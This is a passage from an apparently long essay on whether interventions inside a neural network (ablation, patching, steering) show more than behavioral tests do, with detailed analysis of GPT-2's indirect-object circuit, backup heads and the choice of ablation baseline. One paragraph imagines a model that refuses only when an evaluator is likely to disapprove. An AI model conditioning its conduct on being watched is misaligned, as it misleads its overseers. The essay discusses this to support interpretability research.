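# Do Interventions on a Neural Network's Internals Give Evidence Beyond Its Behavior?

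## What an intervention inside a network is, and why it resembles a behavioral test

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers, sometimes billions of them, that govern those steps, and no programmer decides how the finished network should do its work. So people can watch a network answer questions correctly and still have little idea how it does so.

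Researchers can learn more about a network in two ways. They can run a behavioral test, which varies only the input and observes only the output. Or they can intervene by stopping the computation partway, overwriting some of the intermediate numbers, letting the computation continue, and observing what changes. Interventions are the main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow. Researchers use them to support claims about how a network computes and, occasionally, about its goals.

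Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, compare the shift from testing a network's behavior to studying its internals with psychology's move from behaviorism, which studied only observable behavior, to cognitive neuroscience. That seems right as a description of the motive. But an intervention usually ends with the researcher reading the output, as a behavioral tester would. If researchers look only at the output, it is fair to ask whether the experiment yields a new kind of evidence or is another behavioral test run under unusual conditions.

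### Where an intervention takes place

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes numbers from the layer before and produces new ones. An activation is any number or vector (list of numbers) that the network computes. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, first split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a vector. Every layer adds something to that vector, and the running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. Attention heads do some of this adding by collecting information from the streams at other positions and adding the result to the stream at their own. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the residual stream to an addressable memory in which each head uses only a small part of the space.

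The site is the place where a researcher intervenes. It can be a whole layer, a single token position, one head, or a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers use directions because single neurons often have several functions. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers call a direction a feature when they give it a readable label, such as "refusal".

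### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or the value from another input. Millière and Buckner describe a procedure, due to Ravfogel and colleagues, that can test whether a language model uses grammatical number when it chooses between "is" and "are". The researcher trains a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict "singular" or "plural" from the activations, then deletes the part of the activations on which the probe relies. She repeats this with new probes trained on what is left until they find nothing more, then runs the rest of the network on what remains. If the network now picks the wrong verb more often, it was using the deleted information or something deleted along with it.

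Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on a different input. Millière and Buckner's example begins with the prompt "The capital of France is", on which the network answers "Paris"; the researcher stores all the activations. She then runs "The capital of Germany is", and at one chosen site she swaps in the stored value from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that site carried information about the country which the rest of the network used. (Patching can go in either direction between a normal run and an altered one. Noising breaks a behavior and denoising restores it, and the two support different conclusions.)

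Steering adds a chosen vector to a network's activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about causal reasoning in interpretability research, uses refusal as its running example. A researcher has a vector v associated with declining requests, adds it at strength α, and finds that the network declines more often as she raises α and less often as she lowers it.

A little notation makes the comparison with behavioral testing exact. Let x be the input, s(x) the state at the site when the network processes x, and g everything the network does with that state afterwards. The network as a whole is then

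f(x) = g(s(x), x).

A network's output can be written as g(s(x), x), where s(x) is the internal state that input x produces at the site being studied. g also takes x directly because information about the input can usually bypass the site through other heads or token positions. A behavioral test measures g(s(x), x) for whatever inputs the tester picks. An intervention measures g(s′, x), where s′ is a state that x would not have produced. Ablation sets s′ to zero or an average, patching sets it to s(x′) from another input x′, and steering adds a scaled vector to the original state, giving s(x) + αv.

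The formula also shows when an intervention is equivalent to a behavioral test. Suppose the site is the entire residual stream at one layer, at every position. All later computation depends only on that site, so g depends on s′ alone, and patching in s(x′) gives f(x′), the output of the other prompt. The same happens at either end of the France example. Replacing the initial vector for the token "Germany" with the one for "France" is the same as running the France prompt. Replacing the stream at the last position after the last layer produces "Paris" by construction. Anything patching adds must come from partial sites in between, where the network combines the state from one input with the rest of the computation from another.

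### The case for calling it a behavioral test

The part of the network downstream of the site is a function g with two inputs, s′ and x. The researcher supplies both inputs and reads the output, just as a behavioral tester supplies an input to f and reads its output. On this view, an intervention tests g instead of f but gives the same kind of evidence.

Interventions also share the familiar limits of behavioral tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of interpretability claims, describes two layers of sampling, in which researchers try finitely many of the possible interventions and test each on finitely many inputs. Someone also has to interpret the output. "Paris" is easy to interpret, but a paragraph in which a model half-declines a request takes judgment, and it takes the same judgment whether a prompt or a steering vector produced the paragraph.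 In their table of causal questions, Joshi and colleagues put changing the prompt on the same level as overwriting an activation. Both are things an experimenter does to the system to see what follows.

Interventions also raise a concern that ordinary tests mostly avoid. Joshi and colleagues note that an intervention can change how the rest of the network processes the altered variable, so the measured effect may reflect where a patch came from, how the researcher injected it, or how strong it was. Steering may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce, and the effects may then reveal little about how the network ordinarily works. Like benchmark results, intervention results can fail to carry over. For example, Joshi and colleagues cite circuits (sets of components claimed to carry out a given behavior) that become brittle when the inputs change, and directions that a probe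 reads accurately but that do not reliably change behavior when researchers steer along them.

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and obtained statistically significant "responses" from an analysis pipeline in use at the time. Similarly, researchers have applied interpretability methods, including some that rely on interventions, to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still got plausible explanations. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network as a control group and counting only the effect that exceeds theirs. This is sound advice for any experiment.

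### What the same view leaves out

Millière and Buckner begin instead with what we cannot learn from a model's inputs and outputs. Their example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Kosinski (2023) found that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic false-belief tasks. Ullman (2023) then showed that performance dropped markedly after small changes to the tasks, even though they still required inferring a false belief. Humans and models may reach the same score in quite different ways, so a test validated on humans need not measure the same ability in a model.

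That episode is weaker support for looking inside a network than it may seem, because Ullman undid the first impression by changing only the inputs. A defender of behavioral testing can reply that we need more and better tests. The argument for interventions therefore has to depend on something that better tests cannot supply, and there are two candidates.

One advantage is specificity. Millière and Buckner draw on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Changing "France" to "Germany" in a prompt can alter activations at every layer, so a tester who sees the answer change cannot tell which activations mattered. A patch directly changes one site, and any other changes result from that one. This makes the patch specific about location, but the patched state contains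 everything the site held in the France run, and some of that may have nothing to do with countries. Joshi and colleagues warn of the same problem with steering, where a single vector may mix several concepts.

Researchers can narrow down why an intervention affects behavior by changing less of the network's representation. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) that tested whether the language model BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it matches a verb to its subject. The experiment altered only the part of the representation that distinguished words inside such a clause from words outside it. Linguistic theory predicts more agreement errors when this part is pushed towards "inside" and fewer when it is pushed towards "outside". Results that matched both predictions would be harder to explain as mere damage to the network.

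The other candidate is access to facts that behavioral tests can't reach. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Telling them apart takes a magnet, because they look the same, weigh the same and feel the same when picked up. Similarly, there may be facts about g that show up only at states no input produces. It is easiest to see whether such facts exist, and whether they matter, in a network small enough to check completely.

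### Four networks that no input can tell apart

Suppose four networks each take an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copy it to two internal nodes, A and B. The networks differ only in the last step. One outputs A OR B, which is 1 if at least one node is 1. Another outputs A AND B, which is 1 only if both are. The remaining two output A alone and B alone. Since A and B always equal X, all four networks return X on both possible inputs, so even an exhaustive behavioral test finds no difference between them.

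If A is the site instead, setting A to 1 when X is 0 leaves B at 0, and setting A to 0 when X is 1 leaves B at 1.

| Output rule | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 1, A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has a different pair of values in the last two columns, so the two interventions together distinguish rules that no ordinary input can. Combined with the behavior, they fully determine the rule. The output depends on the pair (A, B), which has four possible values. Ordinary inputs reach only (0,0) and (1,1), where the behavior fixes the outputs at 0 and 1. The outputs at (1,0) and (0,1) can each be 0 or 1, which gives four possible rules, all listed in the table.

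If A and B copy X on every input that will ever arrive, the four networks differ only in mechanism and are interchangeable for anyone who only uses them. We can seldom be sure of this in real networks. Two internal signals may agree on every input in a test set and differ on a later one, and then the OR network and the AND network will give different answers. In that case, the intervention will have predicted behavior on inputs that nobody had tried.

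*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the OR network as a warning that a badly chosen intervention can be as uninformative as an input. Setting A to zero leaves the output correct because B still carries X, and setting B to zero leaves it correct because A does. A researcher who ablates one node at a time will conclude that neither matters. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in large language models, where other components can make up for an ablated one. They named it the hydra effect.

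A common way to check a proposed circuit, ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the behavior survives, does no better here. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Only the empty circuit fails, because it returns 0 when X is 1. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because A alone and B alone are equally small, and exchanging the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no even-handed rule can choose between them. Interventions that set one node to 1 when X is 0 do settle the question. Setting A to 1, which is a patch from the run on X = 1, makes the network output 1, whereas the account on which only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the account on which only A matters, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

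The example supports both sides. Interventions can reveal facts about a network that inputs cannot. But the four-row table was possible only because two interventions covered every case that inputs missed. Ten nodes that all copy X have 1,024 combinations of values. Inputs produce two of them, which leaves 1,022 to set by intervention. Nobody will test every combination in a language model, so a researcher samples a few interventions and generalizes, as a tester does with prompts.

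### Pearl's three levels, and claims that outrun them

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joshi and colleagues apply them to interpretability using refusal.

At the level of *association*, the question is whether two things go together. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the model uses the information, and it does not always show that training put it there. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer of BERT, but at no layer could a statistical test distinguish them from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

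*Intervention*, the next level, concerns whether changing one thing changes another. Pearl writes do(h = h′) for setting a variable h to the value h′ from outside, rather than waiting until it takes that value by itself. Overwriting an activation and measuring the refusal rate is an experiment at this level. If the rate changes, the result supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should decline).

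A *counterfactual* question is about a specific case that has already happened, such as whether the model would have refused a prompt on which a jailbreak worked if a given activation had been different. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: work out the background conditions of the actual run, make the change, and compute the result with those conditions held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching carries out only the second step, so counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable.

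That seems too strict for claims about activations. Anyone can repeat a network's computation. Once the input and any random numbers used to pick words are recorded, there are no hidden background conditions to infer, and g(s′, x) is the output that would have occurred. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lends some support to this reading by treating a network together with its inputs as a fully specified causal model. The difficulty is real for claims about concepts. The claim "Had the model registered this request as harmful, it would have refused" leaves unspecified which s′ counts as registering harm. Many states might qualify, they might give different outputs, and a record of the run would not show which one to use.

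Joshi and colleagues' main criticism is that papers often describe evidence from one level as if it came from a higher one. They tested this in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the level of each method with the level that the claim's wording suggests. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their evidence. Most of these were one level too high, typically because they described a patching result as the discovery of "the circuit". Another group, 12.4% of all scored claims, was two levels too high, for example because a paper concluded from a probe's success that "the model encodes X".

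The figure is uncertain partly because language models did the labeling, and seven of them given the same instructions agreed only moderately on the gaps (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The figure depends heavily on placing verbs like "encodes" at the counterfactual level, though many researchers use that verb loosely to mean "is decodable from". When Joshi and colleagues excused the claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47.0%. They say that the study measures how a reader could interpret the wording and does not show that the findings are wrong. On that reading, it is good evidence that an abstract's wording is a poor guide to what an experiment established, but weak evidence of anything further.

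### Behavior, mechanism and goals

Pearl's levels sort the evidence, and it also helps to sort the claims by what they are about, because the same intervention can support one claim and give little evidence about another.

A claim about behavior concerns f, or which outputs follow which inputs over some range. Behavioral tests directly address such claims, for example "this model refuses requests for malware." Interventions can still be relevant if they give reasons to expect the pattern to hold or break on inputs outside the test set. A claim about mechanism concerns s and g, or what the network computes along the way and how later parts use it. "Adding this vector at this layer raises the refusal rate" is a modest claim about mechanism, and "this direction is where the model decides to refuse" is a much stronger one.

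A claim about a network's goals concerns the outcome its outputs tend to bring about, and would still bring about by other means if circumstances changed. Two models might refuse the same requests, one depending on whether a request would lead to harm and the other on whether an evaluator is likely to disapprove. They may never differ on an ordinary test. The same steering vector might also increase or decrease refusal in both, so a successful steering experiment would show something about the mechanism of refusal but not about the goal behind it. To learn about the goal, a researcher would have to change the model's internal representation of harm or of the evaluator and see whether its refusals change to match.

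## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: necessity and sufficiency

Given the words "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, it is tiny by today's standards. Its handling of such sentences is probably the most studied mechanism in any language model, because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit for it that other researchers have re-tested since. This work helps show how well interventions can identify the parts of a network that a behavior needs, and how much the answer depends on how the researcher intervened.

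### The task and the circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates. The first clause names two people, and the second repeats the name of one, the subject, who gives or says something to the other, the indirect object. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object's name minus that of the subject's name. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object, whose name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

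These figures don't show which rule GPT-2 uses. It might choose the name that occurs only once or avoid whichever name came last, since both rules give the right answer on every template. Wang and colleagues argued for a version of the first, in which the model finds the names, drops any that are repeated and outputs the one left over. Their circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

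| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers away from "John" |
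| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

*Interpretability in the Wild* found the heads with path patching, which limits a change to one route through the network, whereas ordinary activation patching lets it spread through everything downstream. The researcher records the model's activations on the original sentence and on a partner from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. She then reruns the original sentence with one head set to its value from the partner and all other heads frozen at their original values. The change can therefore reach a chosen receiver only directly or through MLPs, the blocks that process each token position separately. She saves what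 the receiver computes, inserts it in a final run on the original sentence, and lets everything after the receiver proceed normally. The fall in the logit difference measures how much that route matters.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, that had a large direct effect in favor of the right name. These heads attended mostly to "Mary". When the researchers passed a name through the part of the head that determines what it writes, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Next they patched the paths into the part of the name movers that determines where they attend, and found four earlier heads. Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention towards "John", so they called the four S-inhibition heads. They then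 traced back another step and found the heads that detect the repetition.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on *which* name is repeated or *where* it first appeared. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences so that the two signals disagreed. The resulting logit differences were close to 2.31p + 0.99t, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline, where p is 1 when the position signal is right and −1 when it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 when the identity signal is right, random or reversed. Position therefore matters more than identity. With both signals reversed, the logit difference favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary" before. A tester who could only change the prompt could not run this experiment, because it keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the outputs of four heads.

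### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the prompt on which the model shows the behavior clean and the contrasting prompt corrupted. Noising runs the clean prompt and overwrites a site with its value from the corrupted run. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and overwrites the site with its clean value. In the notation of the previous section,

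noising measures g(s(x_corrupt), x_clean),

denoising measures g(s(x_clean), x_corrupt).

If noising a site breaks the behavior, the site's clean value was necessary to maintain it. If denoising a site brings the behavior back, the clean value was sufficient to restore it. Noising tests the site while everything that does not depend on it is still in its clean state, whereas denoising tests it in a run on the corrupted prompt.

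Heimersheim and Nanda show the consequences with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the score of "Prize". No other component affects the completion. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

Noising identifies every part, since corrupting either word's initial vector, the head's output or the neuron's output destroys the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings "Nobel" to a position that still holds a random word, so the neuron lacks half of its input. Restoring the neuron's output works because its stored value comes from a run in which the head and both words were clean. It is therefore true to report that the neuron "is sufficient", but it would be a mistake to conclude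 that the neuron computes the answer alone.

The head in this example is necessary but not sufficient. A component can also be sufficient but not necessary, like each node in the previous section's toy OR network, where restoring either one is enough and removing only one has no effect. Neither result implies the other, and a single sweep in one direction will miss parts of most circuits. Path patching can also test individual connections here. Restoring two routes, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore the answer, because the network computes the rest. In a noising test, the researcher has to leave three routes clean, because the link from head to neuron must also stay intact.

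Both kinds of result also depend on the pair of prompts, because patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two. If the corrupted sentence replaces "John and Mary ... John" with "Alice and Bob ... Alice", the pattern of repetition stays the same. A head whose output depends only on that pattern will have nearly the same value in both runs, so noising it will have almost no effect. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place, the loss was less than 8% of the loss from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they patched the same heads from sentences with the position signal altered, it was at least 88%. "Necessary" here means "necessary to keep the answer from changing when this particular thing about the sentence changes". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences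 for finding out what each component tracks, and wide ones, such as changing all the names, for checking a finished circuit.

### How much of the behavior the circuit recovers

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by noising the heads outside it. They replaced each of those heads' outputs, at each position, with its average over the three-name sentences, and left the circuit's 26 heads running. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of it, a score called faithfulness. This tests sufficiency, because if the behavior survives without the other heads' normal outputs, the circuit is enough to produce it.

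Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they knocked out "everything else." Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but knocking out all of them together changed the logit difference to −1.1, in favor of the wrong name. The 87% is therefore the result for the 26 heads plus all the MLPs.

A circuit can also score high without containing everything involved in the task. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the published circuit's 0.46. They therefore added a harder criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The published circuit did so when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But an automated search found sets whose removal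 left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer. Other heads had compensated. The team selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the knockout and named them backup name movers.

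McGrath and colleagues' work on the hydra effect gives a rough size for such compensation in general. Heimersheim and Nanda report that later layers made up about 0.7 of the lost effect. A head that adds 1 to the right answer's score would then appear to add 0.3 when ablated, which is smaller but still visible. The shrinkage is more severe in the indirect-object circuit, where a researcher who judged heads only by the damage from removing them would dismiss the three that do most to produce the answer.

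Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same effect on their own sentences. Removing the name movers reduced the margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them along with the eight backups reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects. They also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model, because removing either has no effect. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This method ranks a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

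They then checked that these heads cause the recovery. After removing the name movers, they held the recovered heads at their values in the intact model, and the margin fell sharply. This experiment is about as direct as interventions get, because it blocks the suspected cause of a recovery and the recovery goes away. Adding the recovered heads to an incomplete version of the circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half the gap remains.

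Why should a model contain spare parts that it never uses? Wang and colleagues guessed at dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so rewards redundancy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that the parts are spare. On their account, a component that appears to step in was already at work, pushing against the upstream signal, and it pushes less when there is less to oppose. They write the support that a downstream component r gives to the right answer as

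E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where λ is the amount of signal left upstream (1 in the untouched run), own_r is what r contributes regardless, and γ_r is a fixed slope. If γ_r is negative, removing the signal raises r's contribution without anything having switched on. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 downstream components had a slope reliably different from zero. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

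Ten heads is a small sample, and three of them did not fit. But the account matches something Wang and colleagues noticed in 2022 without explaining it. One of the negative name movers, which works against the right name in ordinary runs, worked in favor of it once the name movers were gone. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the 5% drop is a large loss partly offset by several other heads that stop suppressing the right name, so it is little evidence of redundancy in the usual sense of a second copy taking over. On either account, the drop is a poor measure of what the name movers contribute in ordinary runs. Path patching gives a better measure because it freezes the other heads, which prevents them from compensating.

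### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, mean ablation replaces it with an average, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on one other input, which is the same operation as noising. Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the activation's usual level. They instead averaged over the three-name sentences, which keeps what those sentences share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies between them.

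In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-scored the published circuit with other reasonable ablation choices. They replaced averages with single resampled values, ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out, and ablated edges (connections from one component to a later one) instead of whole components. The score moved from 87% to well above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means it favors the wrong name. The version that ablates edges at specific positions, which Miller and colleagues consider closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, had a median well over 100%.

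Even with the original method, the 87% describes an average. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with the middle half of them spread over as much as 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. (Outliers like that are what one would expect if the full model's own logit difference, the denominator, is sometimes close to zero.)

Miller and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the question being asked. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that they could check completely because it was compiled from a known algorithm. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the edge appears unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge appears necessary. Both results are right, and whether the edge belongs in the circuit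 depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, whether GPT-2's circuit should include the parts that make it produce *some* name depends on what one wants to explain.

The same split occurs in a newer model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capitals and picked 12 neurons by how much damage zeroing them did. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin between the right and wrong option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made no difference. The effect carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones, where the cut was 24%. These results are strong by the usual standards, but when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from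 their average on other questions. The answer depends on the neurons staying near their usual level, but there is no sign that they hold information about particular capitals.

The axis that Ahmad and colleagues use for λ puts all three baselines on one scale. For a pair of inputs, take the component's two activations, their midpoint m and their difference Δ. Writing in a value v amounts to a dose of

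λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The original activation is a dose of 1, the partner's is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which depends on where the activations lie. If a neuron's activation is near 2.5 and differs by 0.2 between two questions, setting it to zero is a dose with a magnitude of about 25. This is far outside the range from −1 to 1 that ordinary inputs cover and within which Ahmad and colleagues claim their law holds, so we should not expect zero ablation to give the same result as resampling.

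Yavuz's neurons have a high level and little difference between inputs. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out a case that leans the other way. In his idealized network, each component adds a number to a running score, and the sign of the score determines the decision. With two components, his construction comes to this:

| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Decision |
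|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Input B | −½ | −½ | −1 | B |
| Input B, component 1 patched from A | 1 | −½ | ½ | A |
| Input B, component 1 set to zero | 0 | −½ | −½ | B |

The components are interchangeable, so patching either one flips the decision but zeroing either one does not. Khemais proves that such cases exist for any number of components, from two upwards. A patch moves the score by the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, here 1½, while an ablation moves it by the component's value on the current input, here ½. Neither quantity limits the other. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the decision but not necessary for it, and an experimenter who used only one of the two methods would find only one of these facts.

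The third row is denoising if A is the clean input and noising if B is. Either component is necessary for decision B when the replacement comes from A, and unnecessary when the replacement is zero. The results look just like self-repair, which is impossible in this network because no component takes another's output as input. The proof shows that a gap between patching and ablation is not by itself evidence of backups. It cannot show how often gaps in real networks arise this way, since later components in a transformer do take input from earlier ones, and Gong and colleagues' freezing experiment shows that this matters in GPT-2.

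### The choice of metric, and 15,840 analyses of one task

The choice of readout also affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, denoised GPT-2's heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. They corrupted the second mention of the subject either by replacing it with the other name or by adding random noise to its vector. With name replacement, they detected one of the two negative name movers using the probability of the right answer, and both using the logit difference. This is probably because the right name's probability is already close to zero in the corrupted run, so a head that lowers it further has little visible effect. With random noise, one of the duplicate-token heads looked harmful to the task, although it helps on clean sentences.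 No combination of corruption method and these two readouts detected more than one of the three name movers. A one-head-at-a-time sweep would have missed most of the heads that write the answer, which is why Wang and colleagues needed path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

Researchers who use faithfulness as their metric must still decide how much is enough, and two reasonable thresholds can give circuits of very different sizes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, in a conventionally trained model, an indirect-object circuit needed 1,000 edges to recover 85% of the behavior, 4,000 to recover 90%, and 16,000 to recover 95%.

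Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied all these choices together. He ran automated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task under 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt format and random seed. Every setting came from a published implementation, and he registered the analysis plan in advance. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers that contribute most and the size of the circuit. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that passed the threshold. Among those, two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit concentrated in the early layers, and the next most common described a small circuit concentrated in the late layers. Fixing the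 metric, the most influential single choice, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. This overstates the disagreement, because the figure divides the shared edges by all the edges in either circuit, and the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge one, the two overlap by 1% without contradicting each other, and about a third of the circuits had 10 edges. The fairer comparison holds size fixed and leaves it out of the statements being compared. Even then, the analyses disagreed 27.1% of the time about whether the early, middle or late layers contribute most. Randomly drawn circuits of matched size disagreed more often, so the discovered ones carry information. About half of the sample also came from a single metric that almost never rejected a circuit. The study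 is therefore good evidence against trusting one run of an automated tool, but weaker evidence against a circuit that a team has analyzed head by head, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Compared with testing more sentences

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design a purely behavioral test. If GPT-2 finds the answer by dropping repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They repeated Mary's name by putting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the opening example. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

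This result counts against the rule of avoiding the last name, which would give "Mary" every time. It also shows that the three-step rule is incomplete, because that rule gives no answer when both names are repeated, yet the model still favored "Mary" in about 77% of cases. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. They used the circuit to choose which sentences to try, but learned how the model behaves on them through ordinary testing.

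Testing the model on more sentences would not have revealed the backup heads, or that the position of the repeated name matters more than its identity. Both are facts about mechanism, and they concern combinations of internal states that the model does not reach by reading a sentence. The claims about necessity and sufficiency that survive later scrutiny hold only under certain conditions.

The best-supported necessity claim is about the S-inhibition heads. Removing all four from the circuit left a logit difference of 0.24. When Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads, the full model behaved much like the circuit, so it appears to need the S-inhibition heads too. This claim applies when the removed heads' outputs are replaced with values from sentences in which no name repeats. The name movers write the answer in an ordinary run, but they are not necessary, either singly or together.

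The 26 heads are sufficient to recover most of the average logit difference, provided that all the MLPs keep running and every other head's output is fixed at its average for the template. They don't do so reliably on individual sentences, and a smaller set of heads did as well on the same score. Yavuz found a similar lack of uniqueness on questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Patching 12 neurons from the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons were each enough to do this, so showing that one group is sufficient does not show that it is the only mechanism.

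## Networks that give the same outputs by different computations

Whole networks can also give the same output for every input while computing it differently, as the OR and AND networks did. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which experiments can tell such networks apart and how many trials those experiments need.

### A recurrent network and a chain

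The main example starts with a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other. It has four units, each on or off, that all update at once. Each unit takes the other three as inputs and should turn on if an odd number of them are on, a rule known as parity. The units are noisy, so they follow the rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, and do the opposite otherwise.

The alternative is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel only one way. Its first unit takes either of its two states with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697. In both networks, the experimenter sets all the units, treats unit 1 as the input, and lets the network update twice. The output is then the state of unit 1 in the recurrent network, or of unit 3 in the chain.

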